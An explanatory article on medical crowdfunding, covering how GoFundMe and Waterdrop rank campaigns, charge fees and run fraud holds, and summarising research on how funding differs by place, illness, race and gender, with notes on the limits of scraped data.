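# Medical crowdfunding: how ranking, AI-written appeals and fraud checks affect who gets funded

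## How medical crowdfunding works and where a platform influences it

Medical crowdfunding means asking the public, through a website, to help pay for health care or related costs, such as travel to a hospital or rent during months without work. Someone writes a page about one patient's need, sets a target sum and shares the link, and anyone who reads the page can give. GoFundMe, founded in 2010, is the best-known platform in the United States. Large platforms in China include Qingsongchou and Waterdrop's platform. A few campaigns raise large sums, but most raise little. Donors supply the money, but the platform company decides which campaigns strangers see, offers software that helps write the appeals, and can stop a campaign or a payout it finds suspicious.

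Patients crowdfund for the treatment itself where insurance reaches few people or pays only part of a hospital bill. Where most people are insured, campaigns ask for help with what insurance leaves out, such as excluded drugs, deductibles, travel and lost wages. Insured Americans often need help with uncovered costs too. *GoFundMe Is Not Closing the Gap for Unaffordable Health Care*, a KFF Health News article published by Truthout, describes the case of Andrea Coy, whose one-year-old son needed a helicopter transfer between hospitals. The air-ambulance company billed nearly $65,000, and her insurer paid a little over $28,000. Coy got the remaining balance down to $5,000, but the family also owed $12,000 for the boy's treatment, and a hospital financial aid officer suggested GoFundMe.

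### Scale

GoFundMe passed $40 billion in total donations in May 2025 (GoFundMe, 2026). Its home page, *The #1 Crowdfunding and Fundraising Platform*, reports an average of more than $50 million a week based on 2023 and 2024 data, or about $2.6 billion a year. Both figures include non-medical fundraisers. Part of the growth in total donations from $9 billion in 2019 came from GoFundMe's 2022 purchase of Classy, a service for donating to nonprofits, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted. In 2025 donors made more than 47 million gifts to individual fundraisers and 32 million to nonprofits (GoFundMe, 2025).

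The medical share of the money raised on GoFundMe is harder to estimate. Fortune (2019) put it at a third of the $5 billion raised by then, with 250,000 medical campaigns a year. A GoFundMe spokesperson later told KFF Health News that medical expenses were the most common category but declined to give a proportion. Organizers pick their own category, and a parent who takes a child to another state for treatment may file the campaign under travel, so a third could be too low.

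Waterdrop's totals cover only medical crowdfunding. By 30 September 2026, donors had given RMB 75.7 billion (about $11.3 billion) to 3.89 million patients through its platform, according to its third-quarter results, *水滴公司公布 2026 年第三季度未经审计财务业绩* (2026). A year earlier, Waterdrop had reported RMB 71.2 billion and 3.61 million patients. The donation total therefore rose by RMB 4.5 billion in twelve months, or roughly RMB 16,000 (about $2,400) for each additional patient.

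### One campaign from creation to payout

Take an invented patient, Ruth, a school bus driver in Ohio with lymphoma. Her insurer pays for most of her chemotherapy, but she owes $12,000 and cannot work. Her niece Dana offers to raise the money on GoFundMe. Dana is the *organizer*, the person who creates and runs the campaign, and Ruth is the *beneficiary*, the person for whom Dana raises the money. Had Ruth set up the page herself, she would have been both. (GoFundMe's own word for a campaign is "fundraiser".)

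Dana starts by creating the page. She chooses the photograph, title and story, and she is responsible for their accuracy. Under GoFundMe's *Terms of Service* (2025), an organizer vouches for the information on the page even when artificial intelligence supplied it. Dana also needs Ruth's consent to publish Ruth's name and picture. GoFundMe provides the form and the prompts, and since March 2026 it has offered American users an AI coach that helps with titles and stories. The coach will also suggest a fundraising goal, but Dana decides the amount and enters $12,000.

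Next Dana sends the link to relatives, to Ruth's colleagues at the bus depot and to members of her church. A *connected donor* is anyone who gives because they know Ruth or Dana, or because the link reached them through the two women's social network. GoFundMe can remind Dana to post again and suggest whom to ask, but it cannot change how many friends Ruth has or how much money they have. Campaigns depend heavily on this sharing. GoFundMe counted more than 72 million shares of fundraisers in 2025. AP-NORC's *Crowdfunding contributions tend to be small donations to help others in need* (2026) reports a poll finding that 21% of Americans had ever given to a crowdfunding campaign, commonly $50 or less.

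An *unconnected donor* has no tie to either woman and finds the campaign through a news story, a search or the platform's own pages, such as GoFundMe's *Discover Medical fundraisers*. Here the platform has far more control than the organizer over *exposure*, which means how many potential donors see a campaign and how prominently it appears to them. A *ranking rule* determines the order in which campaigns appear. It can be as simple as newest first, or it can be a trained model that predicts which campaign a particular visitor will support. Dana can improve her title and photograph, but that won't help with a stranger who never scrolls down far enough to see them. GoFundMe's terms also allow A/B tests, in which the company shows different users different versions of the site and compares the results.

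The *conversion rate* is the share of people shown a campaign who donate. For any group of potential donors, the money follows from a multiplication:

money raised = number of people shown the campaign × conversion rate × average gift

Suppose 400 people who know Ruth see her page, 10% of them give, and the average gift is $50. That makes 40 gifts and $2,000. If 5,000 strangers also see it, 0.2% of them give, and their average gift is $30, they add 10 gifts and $300. If the platform ranks the campaign higher and 50,000 strangers see the same page instead, they would contribute $3,000 at the same conversion rate and average gift, more than the people who know Ruth.

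That calculation may overstate the benefit of more exposure. The additional strangers may care less about the campaign than the first 5,000 did, so the conversion rate would fall as exposure grows. Some of those who give to Ruth might also otherwise have given to another patient further down the list. Ruth gains either way, but in the second case the platform has moved money between patients without increasing the total. A raw conversion rate is also a poor measure of how persuasive a page is, because Ruth's rate depends heavily on whether her cousins or strangers see the page.

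Platforms closely track *engagement metrics*, the measured donor responses, such as clicks, shares or donations, that they try to increase. When GoFundMe launched its AI coach, it described the early results in terms of funds raised, early donations and engagement.

GoFundMe may check the campaign while it is raising money. Its terms disclaim responsibility for verifying what organizers write, but Dana must cooperate if the company asks for evidence. It may want documents about Ruth's illness, an account of how Dana will spend the money, or proof that Ruth agrees to the plan. Any visitor can prompt an investigation by using the "Report" button. The company can respond with a *suspension*, which takes the campaign offline and stops donations during a review, or a *hold*, which blocks the withdrawal of money already donated. Dana controls how quickly and fully she replies, but GoFundMe decides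 whether the reply is good enough, and its terms reserve most such decisions to its "sole discretion".

The last step is the withdrawal. Dana gives up control of the donations once she adds Ruth as beneficiary, and Ruth enters her own bank details. GoFundMe never has the money in its own accounts. Payment companies such as Adyen, Stripe and PayPal keep it until the transfer, but GoFundMe can still put a hold on it or refund the donors. If Ruth does not withdraw within 120 days of the first donation, the payment companies may return the money to donors or pass it to the state as unclaimed property. In the first version of the example, with 5,000 strangers, the campaign raises $2,300 from 50 gifts. Ruth receives $2,218.30 after $81.70 in fees.

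### How platforms earn money

GoFundMe charges nothing to start a campaign. In the United States it deducts 2.9% plus $0.30 from each donation, according to GoFundMe's *Simple pricing, powerful fundraising*, so a $50 gift delivers $48.25. The fixed 30 cents takes a larger share of small gifts, so a $10 donation loses 59 cents, or almost 6%. Donors who set up a recurring gift pay a 5% fee. At checkout the site also asks each donor for a voluntary tip to the company. Donors can set the tip to zero, and GoFundMe says organizers do not see who tipped. Part of the transaction fee pays card and bank charges, while tips help pay for fundraising tools, customer support and fraud staff.

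Leaving aside recurring gifts and foreign payments, the company's income from individual campaigns in the United States is therefore

income = 0.029 × D + $0.30 × n + T

where D is the total that donors give, n is the number of gifts and T is the sum of the tips. Nothing in the formula depends on who receives the money. Two thousand gifts of $50 bring in $3,500 in fees if they all go to one famous patient, and they bring in the same $3,500 if they go to a hundred patients who get $1,000 each. Only the tips could differ, if donors to one kind of campaign tipped more than donors to another.

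Waterdrop charges the patient instead, and records its fee when the patient withdraws the money. These fees came to RMB 64.3 million in the third quarter of 2026. Donations over the past year totaled RMB 4.5 billion, so the fees were a little under 6% of an average quarter's donations. This estimate is rough, since patients may withdraw in one quarter what donors gave in another. Crowdfunding brought in only about 5% of Waterdrop's revenue for the quarter, while insurance brought in 90%. Tiger Brokers' *QingSong Health Submits IPO Prospectus for Hong Kong Listing* similarly names digital health services and insurance as the main sources of revenue for QingSong Health, a Hong Kong-listed company partly owned through QingSongChou Holdings. A company that sells insurance may have a further reason to want a large audience for its campaigns, because the people who read them are also potential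 insurance customers.

A platform that pursues its own income has a direct reason to increase donations and only indirect reasons to care which campaigns receive them, though the indirect reasons can be strong. In the AP-NORC poll, few people had a lot of confidence that crowdfunded money is really needed or that recipients use it responsibly. A platform that let doubtful campaigns collect freely might earn more at first but lose donors over the following years. It therefore has a motive to pay for fraud checks even when they interrupt donations, but a much weaker motive to help an honest campaign that attracts no donors. GoFundMe is a private for-profit company, and its chief executive, Tim Cadogan, told KFF Health News that it "cannot" be the solution to systemic problems that call for public policy.

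### Three measures of success

Researchers measure a campaign's success in three ways, and the choice of measure can reverse a finding. One is *money raised*, the total in dollars or yuan. A few campaigns collect so much that the average can be far above what a typical campaign gets, so the median (the amount raised by the middle campaign when all are sorted by amount) is often more informative.

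*Share of goal reached* is the amount raised divided by the goal. Ruth's $2,300 is 19% of her $12,000 goal. If Dana had set the goal at $2,500, the same donations would have reached 92% of it. A study that compares groups of patients on this measure is therefore partly comparing how much they asked for. Software that suggests goals can also raise the average share by suggesting lower ones, without increasing donations.

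*Any donation at all* measures whether a campaign received any money. It identifies the patients who raised nothing, but it counts a campaign that raised $5 as equally successful as one that raised $50,000.

In a hypothetical case, ten campaigns raise $1,000 each. The platform then changes its ranking rule and moves one of them to the top. That campaign now raises $12,000, five others raise $600 each, and four raise nothing. Total donations rise from $10,000 to $15,000, and the platform's income probably rises too, but the median raised per campaign falls from $1,000 to $600, and the share of campaigns with any donation falls from 100% to 60%.

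None of the three is a measure of health. Money may arrive after the treatment, or go to rent, or fall so far short that the patient goes without care anyway. Carol Justice, a retired civil servant in Oregon whom KFF Health News interviewed, had already had her operation when she learned that her insurer's cap left her owing $18,000. Her campaign raised about $1,400. A data set would record a campaign that received donations and covered about 8% of the bill. Her debt was resolved when she visited the hospital's financial aid office, where a representative decided that, given her finances, she did not have to pay. She had sent the donations to the hospital as they came in, and it had not returned them when the article appeared.

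## How much campaigns raise, by place, income and illness

Carol Justice's $1,400 was close to an ordinary result. The median medical campaign on GoFundMe raised $1,970 between 2016 and 2020, against a median goal of $8,000. Those figures come from a 2022 study in the *American Journal of Public Health* by Nora Kenworthy and Mark Igra of the University of Washington, who collected 437,596 American campaigns, one of the largest data sets on the subject. The campaigns raised more than $2 billion in all. The average was more than $4,600 per campaign, over twice the median. According to the university's press release, carried by Medical Xpress as *For the uninsured, crowdfunding provides little help in paying for health care* (2022), 16% of the campaigns raised nothing and fewer than 12% reached their goal.

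### Failed campaigns disappear from the data

Researchers usually get such data by *scraping*, which means using a program to open public campaign pages and copy the title, story, goal, amount raised and location. Kenworthy and Igra used pages that organizers had filed under "medical, illness and healing", so their data would not include campaigns filed under other categories, such as travel. They compared the results with Census and other figures on income, insurance and medical debt in each area.

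A scraper can only copy pages that are still online, which greatly affects the apparent failure rate. Among campaigns from 2020, 33.8% had raised nothing, compared with between zero and 4% in the earlier years. Kenworthy and Igra doubted that the pandemic alone could explain such a jump. They concluded that successful pages stay up longer, and that organizers or the site's moderators seem to remove unfunded pages after about a year. The overall figure of 16% therefore combines campaigns from 2020, when most of the failed pages were still online, with campaigns from four earlier years, whose failed pages had nearly all been removed. To produce that figure, campaigns from 2020 must make up roughly two-fifths of the sample or more.

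A third is probably the better estimate of how often a campaign raises nothing, although the newest campaigns also had the least time to attract a first gift. Kenworthy and Igra found that the median campaign's donations fell over the five years and were lowest in 2020. Part of that decline would appear even if nothing had changed for patients, because deletions had removed the least successful campaigns from the older years.

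The campaigns missing from the data set probably raised far less on average than the ones the researchers found. GoFundMe reports that at least 250,000 medical campaigns a year raised over $650 million. At that rate, five years would bring 1.25 million campaigns and $3.25 billion. The data set has about 35% of that many campaigns but over 60% of that much money. The comparison is rough because GoFundMe's figures are round minimums and may not fit all five years.

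Kenworthy and Igra's earlier study of campaigns from the first months of the pandemic found much worse results. The University of Washington's *Pandemic-era crowdfunding more common, successful in affluent communities* (2021) reports a median of two donations and $65 raised, against a median goal of $5,000, across about 164,000 campaigns. The top 1% of campaigns received nearly a quarter of the money. The pages were at most a little over a year old when the researchers copied them, which may be one reason so many failed campaigns were still online.

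The estimated share of campaigns that reach their goal also varies with the sample. It was about 10% in the pandemic study. In *What GoFundMe conceals* (North Carolina Health News, 2024), researchers put it at about 17% for health care and emergency campaigns together.

### More need, less money

Kenworthy and Igra's central finding is that states where more people lack insurance or owe medical debt had more campaigns per 100,000 residents, and those campaigns raised less. The average amount raised per campaign in 2020 ranged from $1,217 to $6,132 across states. Mississippi has the highest share of residents with medical debt and one of the highest shares without insurance, and campaigns there raised the least. Campaigns in Vermont, where very few people are uninsured, raised the most, according to Science News' *Medical crowdfunding rarely helps those who need it most*.

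There is a similar gap between richer and poorer areas. According to the press release, areas in the highest household income bracket ($73,000 to $130,000) had just under 18% of campaigns in 2020 and received more than a quarter of the money. Areas in the lowest bracket ($19,000 to $47,000) had 20% of campaigns and received 12%. The average campaign in the richest areas therefore raised at least 2.3 times as much as the average campaign in the poorest. Because this comparison uses only 2020 data, deleted pages affect it less than they affect the five-year figures.

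There is some direct evidence that a lack of insurance leads people to crowdfund. After North Carolina expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, organizers there started fewer medical campaigns, and the average goal rose by $850, or just under 7%. *Impacts of North Carolina's Medicaid Expansion on Crowdsourcing Medical Debt* attributes the rise to the disappearance of smaller requests, because people who had only just needed GoFundMe no longer did.

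The lower sums in poor areas probably have more to do with whom patients know. Jeremy Snyder, a health researcher at Simon Fraser University who wrote a commentary on Kenworthy and Igra's study, told Science News that campaigns rely heavily on peer networks, whose members tend to have incomes similar to the campaigner's. GoFundMe's former chief executive, Robert Solomon, had called the concern about inequality "hogwash". Snyder thought the study disproved that claim, and said that if the company had data to the contrary, it should publish them.

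Another large study supports the finding about money but complicates the one about the number of campaigns. *Impact of Medical Conditions and Area Deprivation on Fundraising Success* (Doerstling, 2025) covers 89,645 medical campaigns on GoFundMe from 2010 to 2020. The researchers scraped 99,943 campaigns in random order from the site's sitemap, the list of pages it publishes for search engines, then dropped almost 7,000 duplicates, 2,561 campaigns that were not in English and a few hundred others. They scored every American county on an Area Deprivation Index, which combines unemployment, poverty, lack of insurance, schooling, internet access, single parenthood and low household income, and sorted the counties into four equal groups.

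The least deprived group of counties has 56.2% of the population but had 62.4% of the campaigns and 70% of the money raised. The most deprived group has 6.7% of the population but had 3.8% of the campaigns and 2.5% of the money. Relative to population, the least deprived counties had nearly twice as many campaigns as the most deprived. Their campaigns also raised about 1.7 times as much on average, so the amount raised per resident was more than three times as high.

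It is unsettled whether poorer places have more or fewer campaigns. In *Evaluation of Internet-Based Crowdsourced Fundraising to Cover Health Care Costs*, Angraal, Zachariah and colleagues (2021) counted campaigns from 2010 to 2018. Mississippi, the state with the most medical debt, had the fewest per resident, and Maine had the most, at 139.4 per 100,000 people. Doerstling notes that even in Kenworthy and Igra's data, middle-income areas had more campaigns than the richest or the poorest areas. One plausible explanation is that people without insurance have more reason to ask for money, but people in very deprived places may lack internet access or may never have heard of crowdfunding. A state could then have many uninsured residents and many campaigns while its poorest counties had few campaigns.

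There is much stronger evidence that campaigns in poorer areas raise less. *Health inequities in medical crowdfunding* (Cai, Kamarudin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies and found that campaigns in rural and economically disadvantaged areas were less successful. In the United States, campaigns from the South did worse than those from the Northeast and Midwest. In China, rural campaigns attracted fewer donors and less money than urban ones.

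### Which illnesses raise more

Cancer accounts for more campaigns than any other illness, and the typical cancer campaign also raises the most. In *Primary Health Conditions Among Medical Crowdfunding Campaigns in the United States*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) scraped 122,682 GoFundMe campaigns that began between May 2022 and May 2023, and recorded 90 days of donations for each. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to identify the condition most closely related to each appeal, and it was right for 92.3% of the 500 stories they checked by hand.

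The money figures from Yu and colleagues cover the 112,198 campaigns that stated a goal and received at least one donation. These campaigns asked for $1.87 billion and received $576 million, or 30.8%, which left a shortfall of almost $1.3 billion. The table gives some of their results, where the missing money is the total requested minus the total received.

| Condition | Campaigns | Median goal | Median raised | Share of requested money received | Money missing | Reached goal in 90 days |
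|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 51,843 | $10,000 | $2,880 | 30.8% | $615 million | 8.4% |
| Stroke | 5,360 | $10,000 | $2,462 | 31.3% | $64 million | 9.5% |
| Neurological disease | 6,248 | $10,000 | $2,186 | 33.0% | $66 million | 11.8% |
| Injury | 10,423 | $10,000 | $2,060 | 31.3% | $131 million | 9.8% |
| Heart disease | 8,659 | $10,000 | $1,954 | 30.7% | $85 million | 10.3% |
| Kidney disease | 4,027 | $8,000 | $1,600 | 25.2% | $42 million | 8.9% |
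| Mental illness | 1,543 | $6,000 | $1,420 | 31.6% | $10 million | 11.3% |
| Diabetes | 1,971 | $7,000 | $1,290 | 24.2% | $17 million | 7.8% |
| All conditions | 122,682 | $10,000 | $2,207 | 30.8% | $1,296 million | 9.2% |

Diabetes campaigns do badly on every measure. The median diabetes campaign raised less than half as much as the median cancer campaign, even though organizers asked for less, and only 7.8% of diabetes campaigns reached their goal. Cancer campaigns have the highest median amount raised, but they also account for almost half of all the money that campaigns sought and didn't raise, mainly because there are so many of them.

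The median mental illness campaign raised about half as much as the median cancer campaign, but a larger share of mental illness campaigns reached their goal because their median goal was $6,000, compared with $10,000 for cancer. Alzheimer's disease campaigns received 33.7% of the money they requested, the highest share of any named condition, but this ranking may be misleading because the group is small. Six of the 386 campaigns raised more than $50,000 each, which adds up to at least $300,000 of the group's $2.4 million.

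These comparisons do not adjust for other factors. Cancer patients might live in richer places, for example, or their organizers might set higher goals. Doerstling's team tried to separate such influences. They used software to identify which of 11 broad disease categories each story mentioned. A story could fall into several categories, and 27.9% of campaigns mentioned more than one. The team then estimated how much more or less a campaign raised when it mentioned a given category, holding constant the other diseases, the county's deprivation, the starting year and the amount sought.

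Campaigns that mentioned cancer (strictly, neoplasms, which include benign tumors) raised 24.7% more than otherwise similar campaigns. Those that mentioned injuries raised 12.9% more, respiratory or nervous system diseases 9.1% more each, and infections 6.3% more. Campaigns that mentioned endocrine diseases, which include diabetes, raised 11.1% less, mental health disorders 7.7% less, and genitourinary diseases 6.5% less. The two studies covered different years and used different classification methods, so their agreement about cancer and diabetes is fairly strong evidence for those findings.

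The differences come mostly from how many people gave. Converted to percentages, the model estimates imply that campaigns for endocrine diseases received about 12% fewer gifts, with no reliable difference in average size. Campaigns that mentioned injuries received about 18% more gifts, but the gifts were about 5% smaller. Mental health campaigns received about 8% fewer gifts, which were about 5% larger. Doerstling suggests that many people may be reluctant to support these campaigns, while those who sympathize feel strongly.

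The reasons some illnesses do badly are harder to establish. Doerstling suggests that donors may think diabetes results from a patient's own choices, or may assume that someone with a mental illness will not manage the money well, but the data don't cover what donors believed. The software could not measure disease severity, and it counted conditions that the organizer mentioned only in passing. Friends may also be quicker to help after a sudden cancer diagnosis than with another year of insulin costs, without any prejudice.

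Which illnesses raise the most also varies by place. *Patterns of Online Medical Crowdfunding in India* covers 2,440 campaigns from 2020 to 2022. Cancer was again the most common cause, at 25.4%, but COVID-19 campaigns, most of them from 2021, had the highest median raised, $3,193, and typically received 45% of what they asked for. In the American data from 2022 and 2023, the median COVID-19 campaign raised $1,815, less than the median for all conditions.

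### Does local deprivation change the result for an illness?

Local deprivation makes a bigger difference than any disease category. After adjusting for disease, starting year and goal, Doerstling estimates that a campaign in the least deprived group of counties raised 48.3% more than one in the most deprived group (95% confidence interval 39.5% to 57.6%). The estimates barely changed when his team capped every total at $1 million, and then at lower limits down to $100,000, so a few viral campaigns do not explain the gap.

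The model multiplies the effects together, which makes it easy to compare campaigns. Suppose a campaign in one of the most deprived counties would raise $1,000 if it mentioned none of the 11 categories. The predictions for the same campaign with a disease, or in one of the least deprived counties, are:

| | Most deprived counties | Least deprived counties |
|---|---|---|
| No listed disease | $1,000 | $1,483 |
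| Cancer | $1,247 | $1,849 |
| Endocrine disease | $889 | $1,318 |

By these estimates, a diabetes campaign in a well-off county would raise slightly more than a cancer campaign in a very deprived one, even though cancer campaigns are the most successful and diabetes campaigns are among the least successful.

The percentages are the same in every county because the model has no separate term for combinations such as diabetes in a deprived county. The study therefore shows that place matters after allowing for illness, but not whether the shortfall for diabetes campaigns is larger in poorer counties.

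As with illness, counties differ mostly in the number of gifts campaigns receive. The estimates imply that campaigns in the least deprived counties received about 40% more gifts than those in the most deprived, while the average gift was only about 5% larger. This fits better with patients in better-off places reaching more people who can afford to give than with richer friends each giving more.

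### What scraped data cannot show

Deleted campaigns affect the median amount raised as well as the failure rate. The median of $2,207 in the data from Yu and colleagues leaves out campaigns with no donations. If a third of all campaigns raise nothing, as in the 2020 data, then 50 out of every 150 have zero, and the median of all 150 falls a quarter of the way up the 100 that raised something. That point is $860 in the 2022–2023 data, so the true median could be well under half the published one. Of the 33 studies that Cai and colleagues reviewed, 29 measured the amount raised, but only Kenworthy and Igra's measured the share of campaigns that raised nothing.

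The average raised per campaign depends heavily on which pages a scraper finds and how researchers treat extreme values. Angraal and colleagues counted 281,881 medical campaigns that had raised $3.66 billion, or about $13,000 each. That is nearly three times the average in Kenworthy and Igra's data, although the two studies overlap by three years. If a scraper finds campaigns through a site's own search results, the sample also depends on how the site ranks them.

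Campaign totals leave out some of the help patients receive. If a member of Ruth's church hands her a $500 check, her campaign's total may not include it. The total also doesn't show whether a hospital later forgave the bill, as happened to Carol Justice. If people in some communities prefer to give in person, a comparison of online totals will understate the support patients there receive.

Campaign data leave out patients who never start a campaign, including people without internet access, people who do not want to publish their diagnosis, and people who expect that nobody they know could give. For this reason, Doerstling warns against using the number of campaigns to measure need. His sample and that of Yu and colleagues also exclude campaigns in languages other than English, so they don't show how Spanish-speaking patients fare.

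Most studies lack data on the patient's income and use the average for the surrounding area instead, so a surgeon in a poor county counts as deprived. County averages are especially coarse, since one county can contain both very rich and very poor neighborhoods. The location may also not be the patient's. If an organizer who lives in a wealthy suburb enters her own zip code, the campaign will count as a suburban one. These studies can show differences between areas, but not how much more a poor patient would raise if she were richer. Donations also vary with the patient's race, gender and size of social network, all of which are partly correlated with local income.

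A campaign page shows how many people gave but not how many saw it, which is the most important omission for judging platforms. The extra gifts in well-off counties could therefore come from more viewers or from a larger share of viewers giving. Any extra viewers could come from GoFundMe's listings or from the organizer's own friends. Cai and colleagues conclude that platform algorithms reinforce the inequalities they describe, but the studies in their review measured visibility mainly by shares on social media (18 studies) and by likes and comments (4 studies), neither of which records where a platform placed a campaign.

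A gap of this size could arise without any ranking. Suppose that only friends see the campaigns of Ruth and a patient in a richer county, 400 friends for each. If 10% of Ruth's friends and 14% of the other patient's friends give, Ruth receives 40 gifts and the other patient receives 56, which is 40% more.

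## Differences in donations by race, gender and social connections

Patients of different races, family backgrounds and counties have different friends, and their campaigns raise different sums. Cai and colleagues searched five databases in October 2024 for English-language studies of inequality in medical crowdfunding. Of the 33 studies they kept, 17 covered the United States, seven China, six several countries at once, two Canada and one India, and 28 used data from GoFundMe. Two reviewers scored each study on five criteria suited to its design and excluded the only one that met fewer than four. The studies that passed were competently carried out, but even a competent comparison of existing campaigns may not be able to show why one group raises less.

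The reviewed studies mostly agree that campaigns for Black patients raise less than campaigns for White patients, and that patients with better-off social networks raise more. They disagree about gender. The review does not pool the results into one estimate, which would be difficult because some of the published percentages describe the average gift and others the total raised.

### Smaller gifts or fewer gifts?

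The main American studies differ on whether Black patients raise less because fewer people donate or because each donor gives less.

Kenworthy, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *A cross-sectional study of social inequities in medical crowdfunding campaigns*, used the most representative sample. In July 2016 they searched GoFundMe by every American zip code, found 165,925 medical campaigns and picked 822 at random. They kept 637 after dropping campaigns that did not fit, such as those for veterinary bills, and campaigns that had gone offline by 2018. Three raters from different racial backgrounds judged each beneficiary's race from the photographs and text. They counted 495 White people, 52 Black people and 66 other people of color, and could not classify the rest.

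Black beneficiaries received about $22 less per gift than White ones, after adjustment for gender, age, state population and the organizer's relationship to the beneficiary. That gap is roughly a quarter of the sample's average gift of about $84. The estimate is very uncertain because the sample included only 52 Black beneficiaries, and the 95% confidence interval runs from $2 to $42. The model did not adjust for the fundraising goal or the illness, so part of the gap could reflect differences in what Black and White patients were raising money for.

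The same study reports about 6% fewer gifts for Black beneficiaries and 16% fewer for other people of color. These estimates are much less certain than their published uncertainty intervals suggest. The researchers used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. In their data, the mean was 43 gifts per campaign, but the variance was about 4,400, roughly a hundred times the mean. Correcting for this would make the intervals roughly ten times as wide, and they would then include zero difference.

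*Investigating Racial Disparities in Cancer Crowdfunding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, also finds smaller gifts to Black people. It analyzed 104,809 American cancer campaigns from 2019 to 2021. After adjustment for the goal and several other factors, the average gift was $86.14 for White people and $73.19 for Black people, or 15% less. The number of gifts did not differ reliably between White people and everyone else. Because every campaign was for cancer, differences between illnesses matter less here, though the type of cancer could still vary by race.

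The study's main weakness is how the researchers coded race. They ran the cover photographs through DeepFace, a face-analysis program, which could not always tell whether the person pictured was the patient. It labeled about 16% of the people as American Indian or Alaska Native, a group that makes up only a few percent of Americans. The scheme had no Hispanic category, so the program may have given many Hispanic people that label. The paper's text and one of its tables also give opposite figures for the share of White people (59.5% or 40.5%) and of men (70% or 30%). Random labeling errors would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. But if the program makes more mistakes with dark or blurry pictures, and such pictures also discourage donors, the measured gap could be too large.

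The pattern is different for organ transplants. Machado, Perez and Papanicolas (2024), in *The role of race and ethnicity in health care crowdfunding*, collected 19,711 campaigns from seven platforms. The median campaign raised $3,050 for White organizers, $2,343 for Black organizers and $2,470 for Hispanic organizers. Goals can't explain much of this difference, because the median goal was $10,000 in all three groups. After adjustment for social media shares and features of the campaign and the state, Black organizers raised about 15% less than White organizers, and Hispanic organizers about 20% less. The adjusted average gift was almost the same for Black and White organizers, so the shortfall for Black organizers came from fewer gifts.

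Machado and colleagues estimated the race of the organizer, which may differ from the patient's, using commercial software that relied on the organizer's first name, surname and zip code. Because the software used zip codes, organizers in mostly Black neighborhoods were more likely to be classified as Black, and the gap may include the effect of low local incomes. The result held when they kept only the campaigns that the software had classified with more than 60% certainty. The review by Cai and colleagues reports that Panjwani and Xiong similarly found that organizers with distinctively African-American or Hispanic names were less successful. Panjwani and Xiong suggested that differences in social networks might be the reason.

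Human raters are not necessarily better than software for every purpose. They can report what race a stranger would see in the photograph, which is what researchers need to study prejudice. But researchers studying social networks need to know which community the patient belongs to, and a photograph is a poorer guide to that.

### Popular campaigns

Saleh, Ajufo and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Online Medical Crowdfunding*, found that Black beneficiaries raised 11.5% less than others (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 19.0%) and that men raised 5.9% more than women. They collected the 1,000 medical campaigns available on GoFundMe's Discover page in each of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States in February 2019, and again a month later, which gave 3,396 different campaigns. These were far from typical, as the median American campaign had raised $38,204, more than 19 times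 the median in Kenworthy and Igra's five-year data.

The sample included only 141 Black beneficiaries, 65 of them in the United States. The American gap was 3.7%, with an interval from 10.7% less to 3.9% more. The model adjusted for illness, goal and number of donors, so it leaves out any gap that comes from having fewer donors. If a Black patient receives 80 gifts of $50 and a White patient receives 100 of the same size, the Black patient raises 20% less, but the model would show no gap. The 11.5% is therefore closer to a difference in average gift than to a difference in the total raised.

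Women and Black patients may be scarcer among the campaigns that GoFundMe displays prominently than among its medical campaigns overall. Women were 39% of the American beneficiaries whom Saleh and colleagues found on the Discover page, but about half of those in the random sample from Kenworthy and colleagues. Black people were 5.3% of the Discover sample and 8.5% of the random one, compared with about 13% of the American population. The samples are three years apart, so the comparison isn't exact. The differences could come from lower support for these patients' campaigns to begin with, the ranking rule, or both.

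The most successful campaigns are also unrepresentative. In *Racial and gender disparities among highly successful medical crowdfunding campaigns*, Davis, Elbers and Kenworthy (2023) examined the 827 most successful medical campaigns on GoFundMe at one point in 2020. The beneficiaries were disproportionately White, young and male, and often had critical illnesses or injuries from accidents. According to Cai and colleagues, Asian men and other people of color in this group received more gifts than White men, but the gifts were smaller and the totals lower. Because the sample includes only highly successful campaigns, it can't be used to estimate how much less an ordinary Black patient raises. However, people are likely to see these campaigns in the news, and future organizers may base their expectations on them.

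### Gender

In ordinary campaigns the difference between men and women is small. Kenworthy and colleagues found no reliable difference in average gift and about 3% fewer gifts for women, but the second estimate has the same Poisson problem as their racial figures. Even as published, it was not statistically significant after they adjusted for the organizer's number of Facebook friends. In the cancer data from Zhang and colleagues, the average gift for men was only 90 cents larger. But one study that Saleh and colleagues cite found that women raised 27% less than men across 850 organ-transplant campaigns.

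Illness complicates these comparisons because some conditions mainly affect one sex. For example, breast cancer campaigns attract much more money than prostate cancer campaigns, so a sample with many of both could show women raising more than men even if donors treated men and women with the same illness equally.

Women run most campaigns. In the random sample, they organized 78% of the campaigns for other people and 67% of the campaigns people ran for themselves, although men and women benefited about equally. Kenworthy and colleagues describe this organizing as an extension of women's unpaid care work.

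The differences are larger among transgender patients. In one study that Cai and colleagues review, 17% of transgender men's campaigns succeeded, compared with 5.9% of transgender women's. Another found that transgender men had started 67% of such campaigns and transgender women 28%, even though transgender women face higher costs for gender-affirming procedures. Differences in the operations each group sought could explain part of the gap in success.

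### Unequal networks without biased donors

Black patients could raise less than White patients even if every donor ignored race. Igra (2020) makes this argument in his master's thesis, *Network Replication of Inequality in Medical Crowdsourced Funding*. Most donors come from the patient's social network, and people tend to have friends of their own race and from their own area, a pattern sociologists call *homophily*. Black and Hispanic households have less money on average, so the people who see a Black or Hispanic patient's campaign can afford to give less.

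Igra estimated from surnames that over 70% of donors to Black beneficiaries were Black and 77% of donors to White beneficiaries were White. If every donor gave 1% of a month's household income, then at the 2018 median incomes Igra reports, a White donor would give about $57 and a Black donor about $34. A Black patient with 40 friends donating, 28 of them Black and 12 White, would raise about $1,620, while a White patient with 31 White and nine Black friends donating would raise about $2,060. The Black patient would receive 21% less, even though each friend would have given the same amount to either patient.

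Wealth may matter more than income for large gifts, because people are more likely to make them if they have savings. Gifts of $1,000 or more made up 1.2% of the donations in Igra's data but almost 20% of the money. In 2016, the median White family had about ten times the wealth of the median Black family.

To test the argument, Igra searched GoFundMe for the names of large American cities in February 2019. He kept 2,618 medical campaigns whose organizers had linked their Facebook accounts. Together, these campaigns had 412,837 donations. Two online raters judged the race and ethnicity of each beneficiary. They agreed 80% of the time, and Igra settled the other cases himself. The results were very similar when he used only the campaigns the raters agreed on.

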